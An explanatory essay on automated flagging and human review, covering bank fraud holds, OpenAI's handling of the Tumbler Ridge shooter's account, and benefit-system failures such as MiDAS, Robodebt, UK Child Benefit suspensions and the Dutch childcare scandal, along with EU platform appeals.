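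A short time limit on a hold is the most useful protection, because it forces the institution to find evidence or lift the hold. The hold should expire automatically, so that the customer doesn't depend on somebody remembering her file. Since October 2024, British rules have allowed banks to delay an outgoing payment by up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The bank must normally tell the customer about the delay, give the reason and say what it needs from her. It must also cover any interest or charges she incurs as a result.

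Notice matters because the customer often has the fact that would settle the case. But she gains little from explaining on Friday evening if nobody can lift the hold until Monday, so fast release requires staff on duty with the authority to lift it. A hardship exemption leaves her enough for rent, food and medicine while the check continues. It should apply without an application form, at least at first, because someone with no money for food can't wait for the bank to decide on an application. Some thieves will take whatever the exemption leaves available, but a cap on the amount keeps that loss small.

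In *An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking*, Walusimbi and Ssentongo (2026) propose a system that chooses the hold automatically. Three models give each payment or login a risk score between 0 and 1, which determines the response. The score is based on the account's history, thresholds for measures such as the number of recent payments, and the account's links with other accounts. The last column shows how many events fell into each tier in their test.

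| Tier | Score | What the software does | Test events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 0.30 | Logs the event | 50,034 |
| Medium | 0.30 to 0.60 | Asks for more proof of identity and places a hold that the customer can lift | 388 |
| High | 0.60 to 0.85 | Places a hard hold, blocks the session and alerts an analyst | 134 |
| Critical | 0.85 or more | Freezes the account, pages an analyst and refers the case to compliance staff | 2,122 |

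Matching the hold to the risk is sound, and the customer-reversible hold is particularly good because an honest customer can end it in a minute. In the test, though, the software rarely used that hold. About four in five of the events that scored above the lowest tier went straight to a freeze, so in practice the system is closer to all-or-nothing than graduated.

The paper is also unclear about which actions need a person's approval. According to the abstract, the system acts alone only at the low and medium tiers and escalates high-risk actions to a person. But the paper lists the hard hold and the freeze among the automated actions, and it reports that the software completed 95% of its critical responses in under half a millisecond, so no analyst approved those. A person decides whether to send the government a suspicious activity report, but only after the account has been frozen.

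For frauds in which criminals redirect a company's regular payments, the paper's system raises the overall score to match the history model's whenever that model is at least 90% confident, even if the other two models give very low scores. Any such score falls in the critical tier, so the history model alone can cause an account to be frozen. The system performed worst on this type of fraud, with an F1 score of 0.064 for transactions. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the share of attacks found.

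The overall results look better, with an F1 of 0.787 for transactions, but every customer and every attack in the test was synthetic. Attacks made up more than 5% of the transactions, and precision would be considerably lower in a bank where they are much rarer. Walusimbi and Ssentongo say that retraining on real data is essential before any bank uses the system. They also disclose that they intend to sell it through their own company. The paper doesn't discuss how long a freeze may last, which matters a great deal to customers.

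### The ChatGPT account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. Five of the dead were students at the local secondary school. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting*. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and had not told the police.

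The company confirmed this in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They banned her but made no referral because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

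According to Bloomberg's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, anonymous sources said that the Tumbler Ridge shooter had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the police. In CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), OpenAI said it was cautious because too many referrals raise privacy concerns and unannounced police visits to people's homes can be distressing.

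That drawback explains why a company might want strong evidence, but under the decision rule the threshold can be very low when the possible harm is this large. Suppose that a needless police visit does 1 unit of harm, that preventing a massacre is worth 10,000, and that the police would succeed one time in ten. B is then 1,000 and the threshold is about 0.1%. A company that followed the rule would send police to roughly a thousand homes to reach one future killer. OpenAI's standard was far stricter, since it required signs of an imminent attack. Most people would probably want a threshold somewhere between the two. A police force that received a thousand reports for every real threat would soon stop taking them seriously, which would reduce B and raise the threshold.

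The ban was the heaviest penalty OpenAI could impose itself, but it was weak protection against violence. It ended her use of one account and did nothing about the danger she posed to other people. It also didn't keep her off ChatGPT. After the police released her name, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, which its system for detecting returning offenders had missed.

In Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*, the Canadian culture minister, Marc Miller, calls the case "fundamentally a human error". He is right that people made the decision, since the software flagged the case and they decided against a referral, but his description may be unfair to the reviewers. If the Journal's account is accurate, some of them wanted to call the police, and they had to apply a threshold set by company policy. Outsiders can't judge whether they applied it correctly without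 seeing the conversations. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, and that the province's attorney general said the company had refused to hand over the chat history. OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

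OpenAI has since said that a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before reviewers can treat the risk as imminent, and that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that if the company discovered the June 2025 account today, it would refer it under these criteria. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which the software flags possible violence.

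The letter dates some of this work to "several months ago", which suggests OpenAI had begun to loosen its criteria before the shooting. Global News asked when the changes took effect and got no answer. If the new criteria were already in force, a second look at accounts reviewers had banned but not reported might have led to a referral in time. Solomon later said OpenAI would review its old cases this way, but the company did not specifically confirm it, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. Such a review is possible only if the company kept a record of the cases it closed.

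OpenAI has also been adding responses that fall between a ban and a call to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that reviewers can dismiss a flag, pass it on for closer review or ban the user, who may appeal. In rare cases of acute distress, the company may notify a teenager's parents, and it planned to let adults name a trusted contact. TecnoAndroid reports that OpenAI may also tell parents when it suspends a teenager's account over violence. A parent may be able to do more than a company that knows only what someone typed, and if the flag is wrong, telling a parent is less frightening for the teenager than a visit from the police. However, it is little use when the teenager is afraid of that parent.

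OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, so the number doesn't show whether the looser criteria have led to more referrals. The company plans to publish its first regular report on these cases in early 2027. The most useful figures would be how many flagged accounts its reviewers considered and how many of the people they reported turned out to be dangerous.

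## What happened where review came late, was nominal or was missing

The best-documented failures of review come from benefit agencies, probably because auditors, ombudsmen and parliaments can make a public body open its files more easily than a bank or an online platform. This section describes five programmes in four countries. In each, an agency collected data, a case was flagged, and the agency acted on the flag. The programmes differ mainly in what a person did between the flag and the agency's action.

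### Late review: Child Benefit and the airline records

Britain pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but after a claim starts, the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), may not hear from the family again until the child turns 16. Some families move abroad and keep receiving the money.

The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find people who had moved abroad by using passenger details that airlines send to the Home Office before a flight. These records show who meant to fly, so a family that cancels a holiday appears to have left. HMRC at first used only flight data, so anyone who flew out and came home by ferry appeared never to have returned. The Home Office warned HMRC that the data could not establish where anyone lived and were only a starting point for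 enquiries.

In a pilot from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office returned 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC dropped a few for simple reasons, such as the claimant's death. Experienced staff then looked up the rest in payroll records and removed 527 people, about 12% of the original matches, who were evidently still working in Britain. Checking payroll records takes some judgement, because a company director or someone with a British occupational pension can appear in them while living in Spain.

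HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 claimants and stopped their payments at once. It found 61% of them ineligible. Even with the payroll check at the right stage, HMRC suspended payments to about 1,400 eligible families before completing its enquiries.

The full programme began in August 2025. HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance staff, but they weren't available in time, so it brought in temporary staff. It thought the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the enquiry, after payments had stopped. If the staff couldn't tell from payroll records whether someone still lived in Britain, that was a reason to stop fewer payments until somebody could.

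Travellers to most European countries now got a form with 73 questions, up from 14 in the pilot. The Home Office data also covered absences over the previous five years instead of 12 months. Nobody had planned this, and HMRC noticed it only later. Staff had agreed the first two changes at a workshop in May 2025. No senior official was responsible for the whole programme, and nobody formally assessed how the changes would affect claimants.

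HMRC told the auditors that it had automated none of these decisions and that its staff had suspended payments by hand, following guidance. But staff imposed these provisional suspensions on little more than the flag, because the check most likely to contradict it came after payments had stopped.

By the end of October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. Those in Northern Ireland were worst affected, because people there often fly out of Belfast and come home through Dublin and over the land border, so the records showed a departure and no return. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, later told a parliamentary committee that 744 of the 826 Northern Irish claimants under enquiry (90%) were eligible. Other flags concerned children who had not yet been born when the parent was supposedly abroad.

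HMRC could have caught this earlier. It opened only about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks, and checking payroll records for a random sample of 100 would probably have found about twenty people with a British job. Instead, it began opening enquiries faster in mid-September. The auditors say HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act, as phone calls from claimants increased. Yet in the week beginning 20 October it opened 5,240 new enquiries, its highest weekly total.

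HMRC then stopped opening new cases and acted fairly quickly. It trained the new staff to do a simplified payroll check, which restored 5,327 payments by mid-November without claimants having to do anything. Other claimants could confirm by phone that they still lived in Britain. HMRC apologised and offered compensation to anyone who could show financial loss or distress, but by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 to 51 people, or about £63 each.

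| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by the payroll check | 527 (13%), before payments stopped | 5,327 (22%), after payments stopped |
| Undecided in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the last column, 59% of the suspended claimants are in the two groups that should have kept their money. The National Audit Office warns that the two stages are hard to compare, so worse flags may not explain the whole fall from 54% to 38%. HMRC attributes the fall to the telephone confirmations, which probably made it easier to pass as eligible. The simplified payroll check was also less strict than the original one and favoured the claimant. The error also runs in the other direction, because HMRC ends the benefit of people who don't reply,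 and some of those counted as ineligible may be eligible parents who missed a letter or gave up on the form.

The table also shows that doing the payroll check first would have spared roughly 5,300 of the 14,156 families. The other 8,800 or so would still have lost their payments, as similar families did in the pilot, because HMRC stopped the money before it heard from them. Stopping payments before families replied therefore mattered more than doing the payroll check late, although most of the criticism was about the check.

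HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had expected from the first year. All of the savings came from ineligible claims, because HMRC had to repay the eligible families whose payments it had suspended.

Since March 2026, claimants have had at least a month to answer before HMRC stops payments, and another month before it makes a final decision. HMRC again checks payroll records first, its travel data include ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys, and it leaves out people from Northern Ireland who travel to Ireland. HMRC restarted with 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how staff handled every case.

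Giving people a month to reply costs little. Child Benefit for one child is £27.05 a week, so paying 9,300 ineligible one-child families for an extra month would cost about £1.1 million, some of which HMRC could recover. The total would be higher for larger families, but still small compared with £60 million.

In his September 2026 update, Marks gave near-final figures for the first rollout, with about 14,400 claimants eligible and 9,300 (39%) ineligible. HMRC had also closed about 650 cases under the new process and found almost half ineligible. Marks presents this as an improvement on 39%, but the older figure includes the 5,327 people the payroll check now removes in advance. Without them, the first rollout's rate was also about half. The new rate may well rise, because ineligible cases take longer to close. At the end of December 2025, only 8% of the closed cases from the first rollout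 were ineligible, and two months later the share was 41%.

Marks now expects the programme to save less than the £350 million the government forecast in 2024. To make up some of the difference, HMRC proposes to search a longer period of travel history, this time with a safeguard against flagging absences from before the claim began.

### Missing review: Michigan's fraud findings

HMRC's staff at least handled each case, but from October 2013 to August 2015 Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS accuse some people of fraud, find them guilty and set the penalty. In other cases, MiDAS flagged suspected fraud and passed the case to an investigator.

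Much of the trouble came from averaging wages. Employers reported what they had paid each worker per quarter, but entitlement to unemployment benefits is decided week by week, so the agency often spread the quarterly total evenly across the weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and truthfully claims benefits for the remaining eight. Averaged over thirteen weeks, her wages come to $500 a week, so she seems to have hidden eight weeks of work.

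In August 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported that it had re-examined 62,784 fraud findings (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). It had reversed 85% of the 40,195 made by computer and 44% of the 22,589 handled by investigators.

These figures can't show that human review halves the error rate, because nobody assigned cases to investigators at random, and the cases the computer passed to them may have been stronger or different in other ways. The agency's review also left out 4,955 cases that had already been settled on appeal. It examined many of the computer's decisions in 2016 and most of the investigators' decisions in 2017, by which time its standards may have changed.

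Even the line between cases with and without staff involvement is unclear. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim release *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) reported roughly 28,000 cases with some staff involvement. Three months later the agency reported 22,589, although the total number of cases under review had grown by more than 10,000. Neither release explains the difference.

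The interim release better explains why investigators got so many cases wrong. By then the agency had re-examined 14,454 of their cases and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. It attributed 72% of those reversals to the averaging of quarterly wages, a practice that the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The other reversals made up only about 13% of the re-examined cases. So the investigators went wrong mainly by applying the same rule as the software, much like the officer who checks a flag against the same faulty payroll record. Another 15% of the reversals happened because the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. An investigator could have tried to contact the claimant during the first review.

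Many accounts of MiDAS give a higher figure, 93%, which comes from an earlier, partial review. Michigan Public's *State review* reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud and that the state had found it wrong in 93% of those it had reviewed so far. The agency says it reviewed more than 20,000 computer-decided cases in 2016. If it reversed 93% of about 20,000 of the final 40,195 cases, it reversed about 77% of the rest. Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, writes that the system's error rate reached 93%, which is easy to misread as the rate for the whole period. The agency reversed about 70% of all unappealed cases, including those that investigators handled.

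In most of the reversed cases, according to the agency's August release, people had received benefits they were not due but had not intended to commit fraud. They might still owe a repayment, but the agency had to drop the fraud finding and the penalty because a comparison of two wage figures can't show intent.

That explanation fits the investigators' cases poorly. The agency's interim list of reasons for reversing them consists mostly of wage averaging and doesn't include intent. The explanation and the list can both be true if intent was the main problem in the computer's cases, which were far more numerous. Even so, the explanation is the agency's own description of its mistakes, and where the agency had only a quarterly average, it couldn't show that the claimant had been overpaid in any particular week.

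The agency was refunding more than $20.8 million by August 2017. The refunds came too late to prevent the seizures of tax refunds and wages, car repossessions, home foreclosures and bankruptcies that Carr describes. In January 2024, a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people in a class action that had begun nearly nine years earlier.

Michigan stopped using the computer to decide fraud cases in August 2015, and the legislature later made the change law. Trained staff now decide every fraud case and contact the claimant or employer when they need more information. The contact is probably the more important change, since people who had only a quarterly average to work from had reached the wrong result in thousands of cases.

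### Robodebt: the same arithmetic over a whole year

Australia made Michigan's mistake on a larger scale between 2015 and 2019. The scheme, known as Robodebt, took annual income figures from the tax office, spread them evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income people had reported while on benefits. A student who earned A$13,000 in the second half of the year, after she had stopped claiming, would appear to have hidden A$500 of income in every fortnight of the first half.

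The agency had previously used such mismatches as leads, and its staff could ask an employer for pay records. Under the scheme, it sent the person a letter and left her to prove the computer wrong, often with payslips several years old. If she didn't reply or no longer had the payslips, the agency could calculate a debt from the average and demand repayment, sometimes with a 10% penalty. The burden fell hardest on people with irregular work, because an average describes their income least accurately.

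In November 2019, the government conceded in court that an average alone could not establish a debt. According to the judge who approved a settlement in 2021, the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) quotes the July 2023 report of a royal commission, which named "removing the human element" as a key factor in the harm.

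An officer who had only the annual figure and instructions to average it would have produced the same debts more slowly. The old process worked better because staff could obtain fortnightly pay records. The scheme removed both that enquiry and the staff who made it.

### Cancelled payments for Australian jobseekers

Australia was meanwhile running another automated system, in which an officer did look at each case but answered only half of the legal question. Jobseekers must meet requirements such as applying for jobs and attending appointments to keep their benefits. The private companies that help them find work also record when they fail to meet these requirements. Enough recorded failures put a jobseeker in the "penalty zone", where she can lose her whole payment for four weeks and have to apply again after a third failure in the zone.

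Before a recipient's payment stopped, an officer at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, considered whether she had a reasonable excuse for failing to meet a requirement. If the officer thought she had none, he recorded the failure and the computer cancelled her payment. This was lawful until April 2022, because the law said the government "must" cancel in those circumstances. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an officer who rejected the excuse had to decide separately whether cancellation was a suitable response. It might not be if, for example, the recipient had missed a morning appointment and turned up that afternoon.

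Nobody changed the software, which went on cancelling payments as soon as an officer recorded a failure. The officers didn't consider the second question, so nobody made the kind of judgement that spared Dana her fine on appeal.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that all the cancellations under this provision between April 2022 and July 2024 were unlawful and had affected 964 people. The responsible department, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), had thought the new wording merely described existing practice. Its policy staff assumed that the lawyers knew the process was automated, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the draft. Services Australia asked what removing "must" would mean, but seems to have accepted the answer that nothing would change.

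Quality checks also missed the problem because they mostly tested whether officers had followed the guidance, which contained the same mistake as the software. Outside lawyers whom DEWR had asked about something else raised it in September 2023. DEWR received draft advice in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. In the Ombudsman's view, DEWR chose to leave the risk with the jobseekers during those months. Another 45 people then lost payments automatically under a related provision that DEWR had not yet paused.

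The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) reported that First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of the people using the employment services. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

The private companies often gave Services Australia little useful background, so decisions depended heavily on how well a jobseeker could explain herself to an officer she had never met. In one three-month period, 61% of the officers' decisions that someone was not capable of meeting the requirements rested on newly disclosed information. This shows how much a conversation can add to a file, but it also suggests that people who find such conversations hard were at a disadvantage. Those people are likely to be over-represented among jobseekers who miss appointments.

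DEWR has since reviewed each cancellation to assess whether a lawful decision would have let the person keep the payment, and it recommended compensation for 651 of the 964 people. Taken at face value, this means a lawful human decision would have changed the result for about two thirds of them. Estimates of how often a skipped decision would have changed the result are rare, but DEWR made this one years later and under public criticism, so its reviewers may have been more generous than an officer working through a queue of cases in 2023 would have been.

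By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of about A$873,000, an average of about A$1,445 each. The Ombudsman considered DEWR's approach unfair. People whom DEWR initially refused had to find old records to get the decision changed, and those who had borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a separate claim. DEWR reasons that someone who would have lost the payment anyway suffered no loss from the error. But it has to guess how an officer would have used a discretion that no officer used, and people go unpaid if it wrongly concludes that they would have lost the payment.

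In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025), DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it. The government also announced A$44 million to fix the system, most of it to pay for human decision-makers, according to the Australian news site The Point (2026). On 19 October 2026, DEWR announced that cancellations would resume a week later. The Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) objected that the department had not shown how its processes would prevent unlawful decisions. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reported that welfare groups had also warned of inadequate safeguards.

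The scale of what has resumed is uncertain. The Antipoverty Centre says more than 80,000 payments were cancelled in one year before the pause, whereas the Ombudsman counted 985 unlawful decisions in over two years. The two figures can't cover the same decisions. The Ombudsman examined only the power used for persistent failures, and the larger figure presumably includes cancellations under other powers. If so, most cancellations fell outside the decisions he examined in detail.

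### Nominal review: childcare benefits in the Netherlands

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority began using a self-learning model in 2013 to score applications for childcare allowance by their risk of error, and officials checked the high-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials got no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

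The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority's use of applicants' nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Whether an applicant was Dutch was one of the model's inputs, so an official could be checking a file partly because the applicant was not Dutch, with no way of knowing this or correcting for it. Amnesty is a campaigning organisation, and its account does not establish how much an experienced official could have worked out for herself.

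An official with only a score to go on will look for anything wrong, and under the strict Dutch rules officials could often find something, such as a missing signature or a small contribution that the parent couldn't prove she had paid. The flag would then count as successful, even if the error had nothing to do with what had raised the score.

An invented example shows how this can hide discrimination. Suppose there are 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch parents, and 30% of each group have some error in their paperwork. The model flags 100 Dutch files and 400 non-Dutch ones, and officials find real errors in 30 and 120 of them, respectively. The flags are equally precise for both groups, but four times as many non-Dutch parents now face a demand for money. An office that looked only at its hit rate would see nothing unusual. It would have to check a random sample of unflagged files to discover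 that the model was no better than chance.

Parents who couldn't account for part of their childcare costs often had to repay the whole year's allowance, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. This disproportionate rule came from the authority's reading of the law, which the highest administrative court upheld until 2019, so even a reviewer who fully understood the model would still have applied it.

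People selected some of the victims without the model. Fraud investigators targeted childminding agencies they suspected and stopped the allowances of parents who used those agencies, without first establishing what each parent had done. The reasoning was much like punishing everyone in a group because most of its members are guilty.

The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The tax authority has had to compensate tens of thousands of parents, and the data protection authority fined it €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data. The tax authority also stopped using the model.

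### The five programmes compared

| Programme | What went wrong | What was missing | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Child Benefit, 2025 | HMRC stopped payments first and checked payroll records afterwards | A payroll check and the claimant's reply before the hold | Both now come first; staff restarted with small numbers and extra checks |
| Michigan, 2013–2015 | A computer decided fraud cases, and investigators often relied on the same wage averages | Weekly wage records and evidence of intent | Staff decide every case and contact the claimant or employer where needed; refunds and a settlement |
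| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | The agency turned annual averages into debts unless people disproved them | Fortnightly pay records, which staff had been able to request before | The government abandoned averaging as sole proof and refunded debts |
| Australian jobseekers, 2022–2024 | Officers judged the excuse, then software cancelled the payment | A decision on whether cancellation was suitable | A two-year pause, partial compensation and money for human decision-makers; cancellations resumed in October 2026 |
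| Dutch childcare allowance, from 2013 | Officials reportedly checked flagged files without knowing the reason for the flag | The reason for the flag, and a penalty in proportion to the error | The tax authority dropped the model and compensated parents; the court abandoned the all-or-nothing rule |

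## Notice, appeal and checks on the review itself

In most of these programmes, the person affected could have supplied the evidence that settled the case, such as a weekly payslip or a ferry ticket home. People can do this only if the institution tells them what it suspects and then reads what they send.

### What the letter has to contain

Suppose the benefits office writes to Dana that a routine check has found irregularities in her claim. She can't tell whether this concerns her job, her rent or her marital status, so she can only ask. If the office instead writes that it suspects she didn't report a job at the warehouse, because payroll data show a payment of 900 euros in May, she can probably answer the same evening.

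The allegation should name the rule as well as the event, because the rule determines what evidence can answer it. Dana Reyes can answer a charge of reporting wages late with a postmark, but to answer a charge of concealing them she needs evidence of what she intended. She also needs to see the payroll record itself, in case the wages belong to someone else with the same name.

The office should tell a person whose file is flagged that software selected it, and whether an officer has examined it since. If nobody has, she knows to question the software's match first. If she wrongly assumes that an investigator has spent a week on her case, she may pay a fine she doesn't owe because she thinks the office must know something.

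The deadline for a reply has to leave time to collect documents from other people. Two weeks is too short if an employer takes three to find an old payslip. The office should also say what it will do if the flagged person doesn't reply, on what date, and how to ask for more time.

People who appeal also need a way to explain their objection and submit evidence. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that, according to the European Commission's preliminary findings of October 2025, people appealing Meta's moderation decisions could do neither. Someone who had lost a Facebook page, for example, couldn't attach proof that it was theirs. In November 2026 the Commission made Meta's promise to fix this legally binding. Meta has four months to add a text box and let users attach up to three files.

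It is unclear whether anyone will read the files. Ströbele Romero (2026) notes in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that Meta apparently automates part of its complaint handling as well as its moderation. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored monitors online censorship, told her that Meta should explain who will examine the evidence and what part automation will play. Dimitratou also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful bans.

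### When nobody replies

Suppose the benefits office writes to all 5,850 people on its list, of whom 900 broke a rule. Suppose also that 60% of the rule-breakers and 30% of the innocent ignore the letter, since people with something to hide may be less keen to answer. That leaves 540 rule-breakers and 1,485 innocent people who didn't reply. Silence is some evidence of a breach, because it doubles the odds. But the share of real breaches rises only from 15% to 27%, so an office that fined everyone who didn't reply would be wrong nearly three times out of four.

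Some of those 1,485 people had moved house or were in hospital. Others couldn't read the letter or were too frightened to open it. If the office fines them anyway, it treats the flag as a finding without investigating, because its only real evidence of a breach is still the payroll match.

A fairer rule is to decide the case on the evidence the office has when the deadline passes. If the warehouse has confirmed the job and its dates, the office can make a finding without Dana's reply. If the office has only the match, it can't make a finding without her reply and should try to reach her by phone.

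Continuing payments are harder, because an agency can't pay someone indefinitely if it can't find them. HMRC ends Child Benefit when a family doesn't reply. That is defensible if the family can later recover the missed payments by showing that it was eligible throughout. But the agency shouldn't record the failure to reply as a breach or count it as proof that its flag was right.

### Explaining a flag without teaching evasion

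An honest explanation to one suspect can help others avoid detection. If a bank tells a money launderer that it stopped him because he paid seven new recipients within half an hour, he and his friends will spread the payments over two hours next time.

Revealing a signal does more harm when the signal is easy to avoid. A launderer can easily slow down a few payments. Dana could avoid a payroll match only by taking her wages in cash or by reporting the job, and the office wants her to report it. A benefits office therefore risks little by admitting that it checks claims against payroll data.

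Institutions usually compromise by disclosing the facts of the case and withholding the software's settings. The bank would list the seven payments and ask about them, without revealing the time limit or how much each factor counted. Institutions may also publish the general kinds of data they use, or delay an explanation until they have secured the evidence. Some let an ombudsman or a court examine the full method in confidence. The European Commission's *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms* describes platforms' duty to give users "clear and specific" reasons for a restriction, which a platform can often do without publishing its detection rules.

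Keeping the scoring method secret does the least harm when the finding doesn't depend on the score. If the office relies on the warehouse's statement, Dana can contest that statement without needing the risk score. If the score is the main evidence, she can't answer the case against her without knowing how the office arrived at it, so the office should either disclose that or drop the matter.

A parent in the Netherlands could have seen every document in her own file and still not discovered that the model counted her nationality against her. Only someone with access to the whole system can check how it selects people.

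### Why an appeal can't replace the review

An institution might prefer to impose sanctions quickly and correct mistakes on appeal, much as large platforms already do. Drecksler (2026) reports in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. For nearly all of the affected users, an appeal was the first chance to get a human decision.

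Most people don't appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports 165 million appeals through the platforms' own complaint systems since the Act came into force, and the platforms reversed their decisions in 30% of these cases. InfoCom's *Δύο χρόνια Πράξη για τις Ψηφιακές Υπηρεσίες* (2026) reports more than nine billion moderation decisions in the first half of 2025. Even if all 165 million appeals had been about decisions from those six months, users would have appealed against fewer than 2% of the decisions.

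*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025, and its tally shows how much they differ:

| Platform | Internal complaints | Share reversed, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| SHEIN | 515,000 | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 427,000 | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 131,000 | 11.8% |
| All that disclosed outcomes | 45.3 million | 39.1% |

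The bottom row excludes Google Search, which reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes. The platforms may also count complaints differently. The European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*, a notice about a meeting with platforms in December 2026, mentions discussions of data quality and inconsistent reporting.

YouTube's low rate could mean that its original decisions were better, that it is reluctant to admit mistakes, or that it gets more unfounded complaints. It issued about 1.5 million suspensions for complaints it considered manifestly unfounded. That is consistent with the last explanation, but it could also mean that YouTube is quick to penalize people who complain.

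None of these rates is an error rate, because people who appeal aren't typical. A business that has lost its main source of customers will appeal, but a teenager who has lost one video may not, and people who know they broke the rules mostly don't. TikTok's 46.2% therefore doesn't mean that almost half of its removals were wrong.

It would also be wrong to assume that everyone who didn't appeal deserved the sanction, and TikTok has come close to doing so. Its *DSA Transparency report* for the last quarter of 2023 defined accuracy as the share of automated decisions on videos and ads that were "upheld or maintained", and put it at 98.6%. This definition apparently counts every unappealed removal as correct. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), an announcement about the first half of that year, claimed 99.2% accuracy without explaining the measure. For the second half, the trade publication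 Global Dating Insights reports that later checks confirmed 97.6% of automated decisions.

Under the 2023 definition, a platform can report an accuracy figure like 97.6% and still have a high reversal rate on appeal. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 videos, 52 users appeal and 24 win. The platform has reversed 46.2% of the appealed decisions but can still report 97.6% accuracy. Neither figure would change if another 300 of the removals were wrong but the users never appealed.

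Even fewer people go to an outside body. The Digital Services Act lets users take a dispute to an independent organisation, but Hughes (2026), who runs one called Appeals Centre Europe, writes in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that most people in the EU did not know these bodies existed when the first ones opened in 2024. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports 14,989 outside disputes in the second half of 2025, roughly one for every 3,000 internal complaints decided. The platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision.

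Many of the platforms' losses on appeal may be defaults. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026. In 72% of them, the platform hadn't supplied the content, so the centre found for the user without examining it. Users won about 88% of cases overall, but only 59% of those in which the centre saw the content.

People who had lost an account did worst. They sent the centre more than 14,000 requests, and over 5,000 were within its scope, but the platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150 cases. The centre overturned about a third of the suspensions in those cases. Its decisions don't bind the platforms, so a user who wins by default can remain banned.

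Decisions took 65 days on average across all types of dispute. Someone who sells through Instagram and gets her account back after 65 days has still lost two months of sales. Michigan's reversals similarly came too late for people who had already lost their homes.

### Measuring the review

An institution can't find out how good its reviewers are without looking at cases that nobody has complained about. Guerrero, of the Queensland Audit Office, advises public bodies to test controls such as human review regularly and to seek an independent opinion if they have doubts. He doesn't specify measures, and all the obvious ones can be misleading.

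The share of flags that reviewers close is the easiest measure to collect. A reviewer who agrees with the software 99% of the time may be careless, or the software may be very accurate. An independent estimate of the software's precision helps to distinguish these cases. If only 15% of flags are right, as at the benefits office, a reviewer who upholds 99 out of every 100 must be upholding at least 84 false ones. If 99% of flags are right, we would expect the same record from a careful reviewer and from one who never opens a file.

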